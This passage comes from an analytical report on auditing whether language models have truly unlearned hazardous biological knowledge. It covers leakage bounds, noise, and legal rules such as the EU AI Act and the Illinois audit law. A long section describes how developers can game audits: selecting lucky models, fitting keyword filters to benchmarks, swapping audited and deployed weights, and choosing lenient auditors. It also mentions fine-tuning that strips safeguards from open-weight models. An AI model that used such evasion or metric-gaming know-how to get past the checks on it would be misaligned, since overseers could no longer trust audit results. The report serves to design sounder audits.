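Here *g* is the pull that the record $z^*$ exerts on the weights during training, and *G* is the combined pull of the forget set. The double bars denote the strength of each pull, adjusted for how sharply the training error curves. The alignment ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the two pulls neither reinforce nor oppose each other.

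When the alignment is strong, a question that shows whether the forget set's influence is gone also shows whether the record's influence is present. To avoid this, the auditor would have to choose questions that are insensitive to every retained record, which she could do only if she already knew the records.

Take κ = 0.2 and error rates of 5% each. Leaving aside the vanishing terms,

$$\beta \ge 0.2 \times (1 - 0.05 - 0.05) = 0.18$$

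She could then guess whether the record is in the retained data with 59% accuracy instead of 50%. If an auditor decides about compliance by tossing a coin, both error rates are 50% and the bound falls to zero.

Catching a developer who did nearly all the work leaks more, because it requires finer measurements. One record in Tang and colleagues' experiments had κ = 2.96 at η = 0.9. Since κ is proportional to 1/(1 − η), the same record gives the following values with error rates of 5%:

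| Share of the unlearning done | κ | Minimum advantage | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.53 | 77% |
| 90% | 2.96 | 0.90 | 95% |

These numbers depend on the leftover terms being small, which the theorem doesn't guarantee for any particular audit. If the training set grows while the forget set stays the same size, the effect of unlearning also becomes harder to detect, so the auditor makes more errors and the main term shrinks along with the leftover terms. Tang and colleagues advise reading the bound as proof that some leakage exists rather than as a close estimate of its size.

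### The experiments

The first test of the theorem used a small classifier that sorted points on a plane into four groups. The measured worst-case leakage was consistently above the predicted minimum. Most retained records had almost no alignment with the forget set, but a few were much more exposed. When the forget set was at most a tenth of the training data, κ was about 0.2 for the most exposed records.

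Larger forget sets protected individual records better. In these tests κ fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{|D_u|}$, so a forget set 100 times as large would reduce κ to a tenth of its value. This is somewhat reassuring for an audit with thousands of documents, although the most exposed records benefited slightly less than the others.

The second set of experiments used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Tang and colleagues trained 128 networks on shopping records and had them unlearn 1,000 of the records. They also trained 32 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and had them unlearn 500 images. As the auditor asked more questions, she became better both at spotting incomplete unlearning and at guessing which records were in the retained data. Ten random questions were enough to expose a developer that had done only a tenth of the unlearning.

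An image classifier leaked more information when all the forgotten images belonged to one class, probably because the retained images of that class resembled them. Removing a scientific field is more like this case than like deleting scattered records, so the retained papers most similar to the hazardous ones would presumably be most at risk.

### Where the theorem stops

The proof requires the training error to be convex in the weights, which roughly means shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights meets this requirement, but a language model doesn't. The experiments on neural networks suggest that the trade-off extends beyond convex models, but none used a language model.

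The theorem also assumes that both parties know the forget set, and that the secret is whether a record, such as another customer's purchases, is in the retain set. In a hazardous-knowledge audit, the forget set is the secret, and the retain set is mostly harmless text that the auditor may read. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that hidden hazardous content must leak.

Such a proof would need more assumptions. Suppose an enclave asks the original and unlearned models 900 secret questions and releases only their scores, 70% and 25%. The auditor has strong evidence that the model's answers changed, but she can learn almost nothing about the questions from the two scores. Tang and colleagues' auditor, by contrast, chooses every question and reads the probability of every answer.

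### Coarser scores

The parties can reduce leakage by releasing less, and the auditor then has less to judge by. Suppose the 900 questions cover 12 topics equally. The model guesses on 11 topics, scoring 25%, but still scores 70% on the twelfth. Its total is

$$\frac{11 \times 25 + 70}{12} = 28.75\%$$

With a pass mark of 30%, the model passes even though it still knows a whole topic. Separate scores for each topic would make this obvious, even though a score based on 75 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points. But the reader would also learn what the topics are and which one the model still knows.

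A reasonable compromise is to publish only the highest topic score, without naming the topic. The pass mark then has to allow for luck, because a model that only guesses on 12 topics will typically score about 33% on its best one. If a failure needs investigating, the custodian can tell a cleared expert which topic it was.

### Limits on questions and repeated tests

An auditor needs four times as many questions to halve her margin of error. If the custodian allows 225 questions instead of 900, the margin at a score of 30% grows from 3 points to 6, and the auditor can no longer tell 25% from 30% with much confidence. Tang and colleagues add that restricting the auditor to questions relevant to the unlearning doesn't by itself remove their bound.

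Limiting how often the developer can submit a new version seems to be a better tradeoff. Ten scores out of 900 reveal fewer than 100 bits in total, enough to encode about 12 letters. Even that can expose hidden data, since ten submissions were enough to find one fact among 1,000 in the cookbook example. The safest rule is to allow one run per committed model and use fresh questions after a failure. This requires more questions from the custodian and slows down an honest developer that wants to fix a problem and try again.

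### Added noise

Adding noise to the model's answers offers little protection in Tang and colleagues' setting. The noise makes the auditor worse at both games but does not change the trade-off between them, and she can undo its effect by asking more questions.

Noise on a total score can be more useful when the secret is a single question. One answer out of 900 changes the score by 0.11 points. If the enclave adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the noise hides that change, while the auditor's margin of error for a model that scores 25% grows only from 2.8 points to 3.0. To detect the difference reliably, the developer would need to run each of two versions about 160 times, and a limit on submissions would prevent that.

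The same noise wouldn't hide a topic, because teaching the model one of the 12 topics would raise the total by nearly 4 points, far more than the noise. If the custodian increased the noise to 5 points to hide that rise, the auditor would miss real failures, because a model scoring 31% would be hard to tell from one scoring 25%.

Adding noise during training harms the model's performance more. Wu and colleagues added it while retraining Phi-1.5 without the forget set. Enough noise removed most of the benefit of having the model from both before and after unlearning, but the model then handled the retained text barely better than before it was trained on it. Mixing in unrelated text, up to ten times the size of the forget set, reduced extraction only slightly. Tang and colleagues warn that a differential privacy guarantee from the original training may not hold after unlearning with a method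 that lacks one, and that noise in training also weakens the signal the auditor looks for.

### Restricted transcripts

If the custodian releases only agreed counts from an enclave, the auditor can't read a strange answer and ask why the model gave it. Letting one cleared person read the transcript makes that possible, but it requires trusting that person.

A proof that the update ran correctly reveals even less, but it supports only the procedure claim. Tang and colleagues suggest combining noise in training and unlearning with cryptographic proofs. They consider it an open problem to design a protocol that catches cheating, protects the data and resists forgery.

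None of these restrictions protects the forget set from people who have both versions of the weights. If a developer has already published the original model, it can't recall the copies, so publishing the unlearned model lets anyone make the comparison that Wu and colleagues used. A developer that wants to release weights should therefore finish the unlearning and the audit first, and let the auditor use the original only inside the enclave.

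## Selective reporting and gaming of the metrics

A custodian who releases only a few counts from an audit protects the forget set but also makes it easier for a developer to mislead readers. Anyone can check a flattering result on a public benchmark by rewording the questions, trying another test or rerunning the method. When the data is hazardous, readers can't see what the forget set left out, which tests the developer ran but didn't mention, or how many models failed before one passed. Because the developer has a good reason to withhold all of this, outsiders can't tell whether an omission is honest.

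A developer can mislead readers without stating anything false by reporting only its best results, or by adjusting the model or the test to lower the score without removing the hazardous knowledge.

### The best of twenty models

Suppose a developer makes twenty candidate models with different unlearning settings, and each would answer 35% of an endless supply of four-option questions correctly. Guessing gives 25%, so each model still knows about 13% of the answers. The developer tests all twenty on 122 hidden questions, the size of WMDP's private set, where a single score can easily be off by 8 points. The standard deviation of a score is

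$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{122}} \approx 4.3 \text{ percentage points}$$

If the errors are independent, the lowest of twenty scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations below the true value:

$$35 - 1.87 \times 4.3 \approx 27\%$$

The developer reports 27%, and readers conclude that the model is almost guessing. The score is genuine, but the developer chose this model for a low score that was due to luck.

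In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because the candidates come from one original model and are tested on the same questions. If any two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score is about 29%. A longer test also helps. With 900 questions and independent errors, the best of the twenty would score about 32%.

A fresh second test removes the effect, because luck on the first set of questions doesn't carry over to the second. The chosen model's expected score goes back to 35%. The table shows how often a model that truly scores 35% would meet a limit of 30%:

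| Test | Chance of meeting the limit |
|---|---|
| One model, 122 questions | 12% |
| At least one of twenty models, 122 questions | 92% |
| The chosen model, 122 fresh questions | 12% |
| The chosen model, 900 fresh questions | 0.1% |

If the developer can submit the runner-up after a failure, the selection starts again. With 122 fresh questions each time, a pass is more likely than not within six submissions.

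Real candidates differ in quality, so a developer that picks the model with the lowest score will often get one that is better as well as luckier. The fresh test measures the chosen model without the selection bias.

Companies have made this kind of selection outside unlearning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4.

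### Choosing an easy forget set

A developer that writes its own forget set can fill it with facts the model never knew. The model will fail questions about those facts after unlearning, but it would have failed them before too. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends checking that the target material was present in the model and that the forget and retain sets don't overlap. An auditor can do the first check by asking the original model the same questions, so she should be suspicious of any report that omits the original model's score. More crudely, a developer can pad the forget set with irrelevant material, which an expert can find by sampling the committed set.

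An unlearning method's score also depends on how far the forget set lies from everything else the model knows. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) measured how much influence the forgotten data still had on small models. Zero is the best result on this scale, which the section on lower bounds explains. One test used CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, and included a method that adjusts the weights according to the curvature of the training error. With this method, the remaining influence was at least 142.5 when the forgotten images were a random sample, but only 10 when they came mostly from classes of their own. Most of the other methods showed a gap in the same direction, though two showed a small gap in the opposite direction.

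A developer might therefore find it easier to unlearn papers on an exotic pathogen than papers on laboratory techniques that virologists use every day, though the papers on techniques may matter more for safety. These experiments show that the choice of papers affects the result, but not that any developer has exploited this.

### Fitting the model to a public test

Tuning unlearning methods to the test is well documented. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of questions to test what the model should forget and what it should keep. Two benchmarks, WMDP and TOFU (a set of questions about invented authors), accounted for 31% of the papers. Four of the papers tested only on WMDP, although its creators had warned against relying on it alone.

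To show how easily someone can beat such a test, Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter for TOFU that searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and returns a refusal if it finds one. Without changing the underlying model, the filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others.

Thaker and colleagues also examined the first version of ECO, a method that detects forbidden questions with a classifier and scrambles them before they reach the model. ECO's developers had trained the classifier on WMDP's test questions instead of the WMDP forget set. The testing software puts a line naming the subject above every question, and many of the harmless subjects have "college" in their names. The classifier had learned to rely on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the line, its accuracy fell to 37%, below the 50% expected from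 random guessing.

Their own classifier, trained on half of the test questions, did about as well on the other half as real unlearning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Zephyr-7B:

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 |
| Filter only | 31.7 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

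A reader could not distinguish the filter from RMU by their results on biology, and the filter reduced performance on ordinary virology far less. But anyone with the weights could disable the filter and recover every answer. When the researchers trained the filter's classifier on WMDP's forget papers instead, it did no better than chance on the test questions, so its success depended on having seen questions in the test's format.

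Such filters can be useful safeguards for a model that customers reach only through an API, but they are not evidence that the hazardous knowledge has been removed. Yoon and colleagues describe how the usual scores reward blocking as if it were removal. If success means that a model no longer gives the right answer, methods designed to block answers have a built-in advantage, and researchers who compete on the score will produce better blocking.

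### The format, the pass mark and the average

Some models fail one question format and pass another. Thaker and colleagues cite a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books through sentence completion but still answered multiple-choice questions about them correctly. A developer that tries several formats and reports the one with the lowest score is making the same kind of selection as the developer with twenty models. The auditor can't detect this with fresh questions in the same format and has to test in other formats too.

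A developer can just as easily choose the pass mark after seeing the results, because several are defensible. On the full WMDP biology set, a limit of 30% seems natural, since guessing gives 25%. But the filtered models described earlier scored about 40% despite having hardly any of the hazardous knowledge, so a developer whose model scores 38% could argue for a limit of 40%. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) lists the lack of agreed criteria for demonstrable unlearning as an open problem for researchers and regulators.

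Averages can hide damage, as the MMLU scores showed. Li and colleagues published the breakdown behind their average, but reporting only the average would also have been accurate. A developer could also use an average to hide a dangerous topic that the model still knows, though the arithmetic on coarse scores shows only that this is possible.

### Leaving out damage to useful knowledge

Developers can fail to report damage without intending to deceive, because the standard benchmarks miss much of it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. For RMU, they took five keywords from each of 200 WMDP biology passages and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword. For three other methods, they did the same with 50 harmful texts on subjects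 such as drugs and weapons. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the unlearned models got the lowest grade, which usually means gibberish or an unfinished reply, on 75.2% of these questions about adjacent knowledge.

Ko and colleagues' other headline figure, 98.7%, needs more careful interpretation. They trained a model to write questions that would make the unlearned model fail, including questions on unrelated subjects, and kept those that produced the worst answers. As one would expect, nearly all of these questions made the unlearned model fail again. The figure shows that a determined searcher can find such failures, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

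When the researchers tried to repair the damage by adding the failed questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning, the model began to fail on other questions. Restoring good answers also made it harder to keep the harmful content out. A developer that reports only the questions it has repaired could therefore make the model look less damaged than it is.

The choice of subjects used to check for collateral damage can also make an unlearning method look better than it is. *PreUnlearn* (2026), which assessed damage mainly by how well the model predicts text, reports that the best advance predictors of damage are measures of similarity between the forget set and the evaluation data, such as closeness in meaning and shared vocabulary. The paper proposes using these measures to screen forget sets before an expensive run, but a developer could also use them to find subjects on which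 its model would look undamaged.

A model that answers questions correctly on their own may fail when they are combined. Thaker and colleagues put a question about a forgotten author and one about a retained author into the same prompt. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer to the first question and got the second right. Models treated with two of the three unlearning methods they tested often refused the whole prompt. For an audit of hazardous knowledge, this suggests including questions that mix ordinary medicine with the removed subject, as a doctor might ask.

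### Testing one version and deploying another

The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena differed from the model it released. Version swapping has therefore been documented in AI evaluation, though this case did not involve unlearning.

The remedy is to have an enclave check the hash of the audited weights before it serves customers. This check catches even small substitutions, but it also rejects harmless changes. If a developer compresses the model or fixes a minor fault after the audit, the new version will have a different hash, which the audit doesn't cover. The auditor shouldn't approve such changes untested, since compression sometimes brings unlearned knowledge back, but a full audit after every update would be expensive. She could agree in advance on a shorter test for compressed copies.

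A hash of the weights doesn't cover the software around them. If the developer tests the model behind a filter and then removes the filter, the hash stays the same while the answers change. The signed record of the audit should also name the filters, the system instructions and any small matrices added during fine-tuning.

### Auditors who reach different verdicts

A developer that picks its auditor also picks her methods. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, questioned the same unlearned models plainly and with seven other techniques. Some techniques add an instruction to obey or a few sample answers, some search for a string of characters that provokes a reply, and one alters the model's activations. The score is the share of the reference answer that appears, in the right order, in the model's reply:

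| Model and what it unlearned | Before unlearning | Plain questions | Lowest of the other techniques | Highest of the other techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Harry Potter | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 public figures, trained to refuse | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B, 30 public figures, gradient ascent | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

Instructing the refusal-trained model to obey raised its score from 0.46 to 0.81, slightly above the original model's. An auditor who asked only plain questions would have reported that nearly half of the knowledge was gone. Chance can exaggerate the highest of several scores as well as the lowest, and the Harry Potter test had only 35 questions, so some of the spread is due to chance, though chance can hardly explain a range from 0.01 to 0.54.

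A developer could therefore get a lenient audit simply by hiring an auditor known to use mild techniques. The table shows how much a developer could gain this way, but it is not evidence that any developer has done so.

Even strict auditors can disagree because their tests measure different things. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, planted secrets in language models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and checked them with the audits that practitioners use. Some audits estimate whether a text was in the model's training data, and others try to make the model reproduce it. Every audit missed at least one of the planted leaks, and some models passed one kind of audit and failed the other. In one experiment, the researchers ran unlearning until a standard check reported that the secrets were gone. One secret still came out in 81% to 100% of attempts by a route the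 check didn't cover.

Extraction tests can also overstate what a model has memorised, because some secrets are easy to guess. In one test, someone who had never seen the model could have reproduced 32% of the secrets from the surrounding text alone. An auditor should use only questions whose answers are hard to guess, or subtract the score of a model without the knowledge from the audited model's score.

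How well RMU seems to work depends on the measure used. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) compared five methods on three model families by estimating how much information about the forgotten data remained in the models' internal activations. Gradient-based methods left a good deal of it even where the usual scores suggested success, while RMU did especially well. But a measure based on activations is likely to favour RMU, because RMU scrambles them. RMU does badly on the relearning test, which should carry more weight in an audit of hazardous knowledge.

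A measure can also fail a model that is beyond reproach. One common statistical test asks whether the outputs of an unlearned model differ from those of a model retrained without the data. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a Google Research post, describes how this test flagged models that really had been retrained without the data, merely because they had used a different batch size. The alternative that Ribero and her colleagues propose compares distances. A model fails if

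$$d(\text{unlearned},\ \text{original}) < d(\text{unlearned},\ \text{retrained})$$

The retrained models passed under this rule, and so did a method that trains on random labels, which had failed the first test. Three other methods failed both tests. The implementations were simplified, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking of the methods. The new rule also has a weakness, because a model that has moved just over halfway from the original to the retrained one passes even though much of the old influence may remain.

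### Lower bounds that can refute a claim

Sarmasarkar and colleagues offer a statistical audit that can disprove a developer's guarantee about ε, the number in the definition of approximate removal that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

The auditor runs the developer's training and unlearning programs many times. In each run, a random draw splits a group of data batches in half. The programs train a model on one half and then make it unlearn that half, while the other half never enters training. The auditor sees only the resulting model and guesses which half was which. If the unlearning worked, the two halves look alike to her and she guesses right about half the time.

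With a single batch that is either unlearned or absent, the reasoning fits on one line. The guarantee keeps each possible model within ε of the reference, so the two can be at most 2ε apart, and her accuracy *a* cannot exceed $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$. Turned round, this gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the auditor is right 90% of the time, ε must be at least 1.1, so a developer that promised an ε of at most 0.5 has broken its promise. In practice, she first lowers her accuracy, *a*, to allow for chance. If she is right 50% of the time, the lower bound on ε is zero, which could mean that the unlearning was perfect, or that it was poor and she didn't know where to look.

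The experiments include a case of the second kind. The researchers weakened the settings of a method with a proven guarantee until the guarantee was ε = 100,000, which is too weak to provide any meaningful protection. The audit still returned a bound of about zero. The test used six batches and 100 runs, so by the researchers' formula, even an auditor who guessed every batch correctly in every run could have reported a bound of at most about 3.2.

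On CIFAR-100, two simple methods, raising the error on the forget set and retraining briefly on the retain set, produced bounds of about 80 or more, which rules out any useful guarantee for either method. But on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, raising the error on the forget set produced a bound of only 0.17. A developer could make this method appear sound by publishing the Shakespeare result and leaving out the CIFAR-100 one.

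Nobody could run this audit in its current form on a frontier model, because even the tests of the simple methods each took 60 rounds of training and unlearning. Even a true ε of zero wouldn't show that the model had lost the hazardous knowledge, since it could have learned the same facts from other texts.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Registering a test in advance removes many of these choices. The auditor writes down the questions, their format, the grading rules, the pass mark and the figures she will report. If the plan is too sensitive to publish, she can publish a commitment to it, and a cleared reader can later compare the plan with the report. Nobody can then move the pass mark from 30% to 40% after seeing a score of 38%. But registration doesn't make a weak test stronger, and the developer may have tried twenty candidates on its own questions before the registered test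 began.

R²esPIR and the scheme of Luck and colleagues guard against selective reporting by drawing the questions at random from a large pool only after the developer has made its commitment. The developer therefore cannot have used earlier tests to pick a model that happens to do well on those questions. However, the test will still be narrow if the pool covers only a narrow range of questions.

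Publishing every run lets readers account for repeated attempts. In the first example, the twenty scores scatter around 35% with a standard deviation of about 4 points. Readers who see all of them can tell that the 27% score was luck, because chance alone would produce that much scatter. An enclave could enter each run in a public log, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped early. The log can't record tests on the developer's own computers, so auditors would still need fresh questions.

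Reporting the score on the worst topic prevents a good average from hiding it, but the pass mark then has to allow for lucky guesses. With 12 topics of 75 questions each, the auditor has to set the limit for each topic at about 39% so that a model that only guesses passes every topic 95% of the time. A model that knows a fifth of the answers on a topic, and so has a true score of 40%, would then pass that topic nearly half the time.

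With 300 questions per topic, the auditor could lower the limit to about 32%, and the same model would pass less than 1% of the time. That takes 3,600 questions, which would cost about $173,000 at WMDP's rate of $48 each. The expense seems justified for a claim about weapons knowledge in a frontier model.

### Announced or secret inspections

Whether a developer should know how closely it will be inspected is a separate question. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, studied it as a game between a regulator and a company that has to delete personal data. The company chooses ε. A larger value means weaker unlearning, which preserves more of the model's accuracy. The regulator chooses the number of inspections *m*, and the company pays a fine if it fails any of them. The chance that it does is

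$$1 - e^{-m\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.1, ten inspections catch the company 63% of the time and twenty catch it 86% of the time. The regulator's payoff is

$$\gamma_1\,(\text{expected fines} - \text{cost of inspections}) - \gamma_2\,\varepsilon$$

where the weights γ₁ and γ₂ express how much it cares about its budget and about compliance.

In the undisclosed version, the two sides choose without seeing each other's decision, which resembles the unannounced inspections that European data protection authorities carry out. In the disclosed version, the regulator announces *m* first. Lin and colleagues prove that the regulator's payoff is always higher when it announces *m*. The regulator could announce the number it would have chosen in secret and get the same response, so announcing never lowers its payoff, and choosing another number usually raises it.

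A higher payoff for the regulator does not always mean better unlearning. If the regulator gives enough weight to its budget, it announces fewer inspections than it would have made in secret, and the company responds with weaker unlearning. If it gives little weight to its budget, announcing leads to at least as many inspections and unlearning at least as strict. A regulator of weapons knowledge should give little weight to its budget, since no fine would compensate for a serious misuse.

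The model generously assumes that inspections are independent, that the regulator always has the best possible test, and that the regulator knows how much accuracy the company loses by unlearning. Repeated tests of one language model are far from independent, because a weakness that one test misses is one the next will often miss too. In simulations with a handwritten-digit classifier of 7,850 weights, announcing inspections raised the regulator's payoff by up to 2,549% relative to a simpler rule that ignores the company's strategy, not relative to secret inspections.

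The company in this game learns only how many inspections to expect, not what they will test. In a hazardous-knowledge audit, the case for surprise concerns the questions and the date. A developer that has the questions can train its model to fail them, and one that knows the date can put a cleaner model on its servers for the day. An auditor can keep the questions and dates secret and still announce the number of inspections, the pass mark and the penalty.

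## Who may audit, who keeps the data and what the rules require

A regulator can inspect a model only if a law or an agreement gives it access. An unlearning audit also needs the cooperation of the custodian of the forget set, who may be separate from the developer. The rules adopted in 2026 cover access to developers but barely address custodians, partly because developers mostly use methods other than unlearning to guard hazardous knowledge.

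### What developers rely on now

No frontier developer appears to base a public safety claim about biological weapons on unlearning. Developers mainly train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers to block what gets past the refusals. Anthropic has run such classifiers on its most capable models since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Some developers also filter the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

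Filters and refusals can treat users differently, which is one reason to prefer them to unlearning. *BioTIER* sorts biology questions into three sets by risk. It recommends that models refuse the most dangerous set for everyone, answer the middle set for verified researchers and the routine set for anyone. A classifier can follow this policy if it has the user's verification status. Unlearning the middle set would remove it for every user, so the developer would have to run a second model for verified users such as vaccine researchers. Unlearning therefore suits only knowledge that no user should get, which *BioTIER* describes as a tiny fraction of biology.

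Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove its classifiers and fine-tune away its refusals. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, cites work in which fine-tuning stripped the safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information about pandemic agents. The review adds that biological foundation models, which learn from data such as genetic sequences, can't refuse requests because they have no way to assess a user's intent.

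Developers who publish their models' weights have the best reason to remove hazardous knowledge, but their models are also the easiest to retrain. Relearning tests suggest that these developers would do better to filter the training data. Unlearning is still worth auditing because it is far cheaper than a new training run, and a developer with a finished model may have no other way to remove knowledge from it.

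### Who should hold the forget set

The custodian could be the developer, a government body or an independent organisation. Each is weak somewhere:

| Custodian | Expertise | Clearance | Conflict of interest | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model well, weapons less well | A few staff at most | Severe, since a mild forget set does less damage to its product | Strong for weights, but the data sits close to the model |
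| Government institute or laboratory | Best on unpublished and classified work | Yes | May favour national companies or want the capability for itself | Classified facilities that outsiders can't inspect |
| Independent body | Good on published science | Usually none | Depends on who funds it | Probably the smallest budget |

The developer is the worst choice to keep the forget set, because nobody independent would then have looked at the data. The choice between an independent organisation and a government laboratory should probably depend on the material. An independent organisation can keep a selection of published papers such as the WMDP corpus, although it would need tighter controls than an online form. Unpublished protocols belong in a government laboratory, which already has guards and cleared staff.

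A government that keeps the forget set may refuse to let even a cleared outsider sample it, because a set drawn up by a weapons laboratory reflects what that laboratory worries about. A foreign customer would then have to trust both the government's choice of documents and its assurance that the choice was sound. The government could instead let a second agency or an ally's laboratory do the sampling.

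Whoever holds the forget set shouldn't also audit the result, because an organisation that chose the documents will have trouble noticing what it left out. Few people know the subject, so the same handful of biosecurity groups may be asked to write the forget set, write the questions and judge the answers.

### Graded access to dangerous biological data

Custodians would have an easier job if biologists agreed on which data needs guarding. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Higher levels carry stricter technical restrictions. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) explains that the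 level of a type of data depends on how much training a model on it would be expected to add to dangerous capabilities.

According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researchers want to leave most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, much as hospitals protect sensitive health records. Nobody can withdraw data already on the open web, so Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke's rules for new data are likely to matter more than any attempt to restrict existing data.

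The levels don't fit a forget set very well. They apply to types of data that biological models learn from, such as sequences and structures, while a chatbot's forget set is mostly prose. They also apply to each type of data separately. Every paper in the WMDP biology set might rate low even though the selection is sensitive, so someone would have to rate the collection as a whole.

A shared scale would let a custodian tell the public how sensitive its forget set is without revealing the subjects it covers. The custodian could state, for example, that at least 90% of its documents rate level 3 or higher. An expert who opens a random sample to look for filler could check that claim at the same time.

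*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that restrictions in early 2020 might have covered data that scientists needed at once. Unlearning has the same drawback and is harder to reverse. A custodian can quickly lift an access rule, but a model that has unlearned a family of viruses will be of little help when one of them starts an outbreak, unless the developer has kept the old weights.

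Other proposals grade access to models and tests instead of data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, proposes tying access to the level of risk. Its example is software that predicts how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads. Such software helps vaccine designers but could also help someone design a more dangerous variant. Managed access also lets the host see how people use the tool. A custodian could keep a similar record of who opened which document, although vetting users and running such a service for years costs money that a university laboratory may not have.

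*BioTIER* comes closest to what an unlearning audit needs. Members of the biosecurity community can access its most dangerous questions only after in-depth vetting, and its stated purpose is to measure what a model can still do after its developer has applied safeguards.

### Laws on evaluation and audit

Of the laws adopted so far, the European Union's AI Act gives a public authority the most direct access to models. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.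 Article 78 requires officials and experts to maintain confidentiality and to protect interests that include national security.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, covers routine testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if they search properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could well apply to hazardous biology. Signatories may also remove material from their public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safeguards. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering training data and training a model to refuse but not unlearning, though the list is open-ended.

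American states have gone further on regular audits, though none of these audits has begun. Illinois was the first to require them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law in July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still picks the auditor, so it may pick a lenient one.

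The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or make copies. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials have a right only to the redacted report.

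For unlearning, three details of the Illinois law matter more than the access rules:

- The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. If the framework promises to unlearn weapons knowledge, she has to check that promise. If it promises only to run a certain method, she may never reach the outcome claim.
- The law excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could argue that a model reciting the papers in the WMDP forget set poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. The reply is that no public source picks out the right passages and explains them to a beginner, but no court has had to decide.
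- A developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that announced it had removed bioweapons knowledge on the strength of one flattering score might be breaking this rule.

California's *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029. It gives auditors no right of access. It also bars them from evaluating work they designed for the company under audit, so an organisation that wrote a developer's forget set couldn't then certify it. Auditors must report any matters within the audit's scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access, so an auditor who never saw the forget set would have to disclose that in the report.

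AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. That is sensible for most audits, but it is dangerous here because ten years of stored questions and answers about pathogens would be a target for thieves. The requirement may also conflict with an Illinois-style ban on taking copies. An auditor could perhaps satisfy both by keeping commitments to the documents while the custodian keeps the originals, but the law doesn't provide for that. An earlier draft would have forbidden auditors to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances, but the enacted text omits that ban.

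CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed a companion bill, SB 813, on how outside verification organisations can assess whether models comply with state law.

### The promises of autumn 2026

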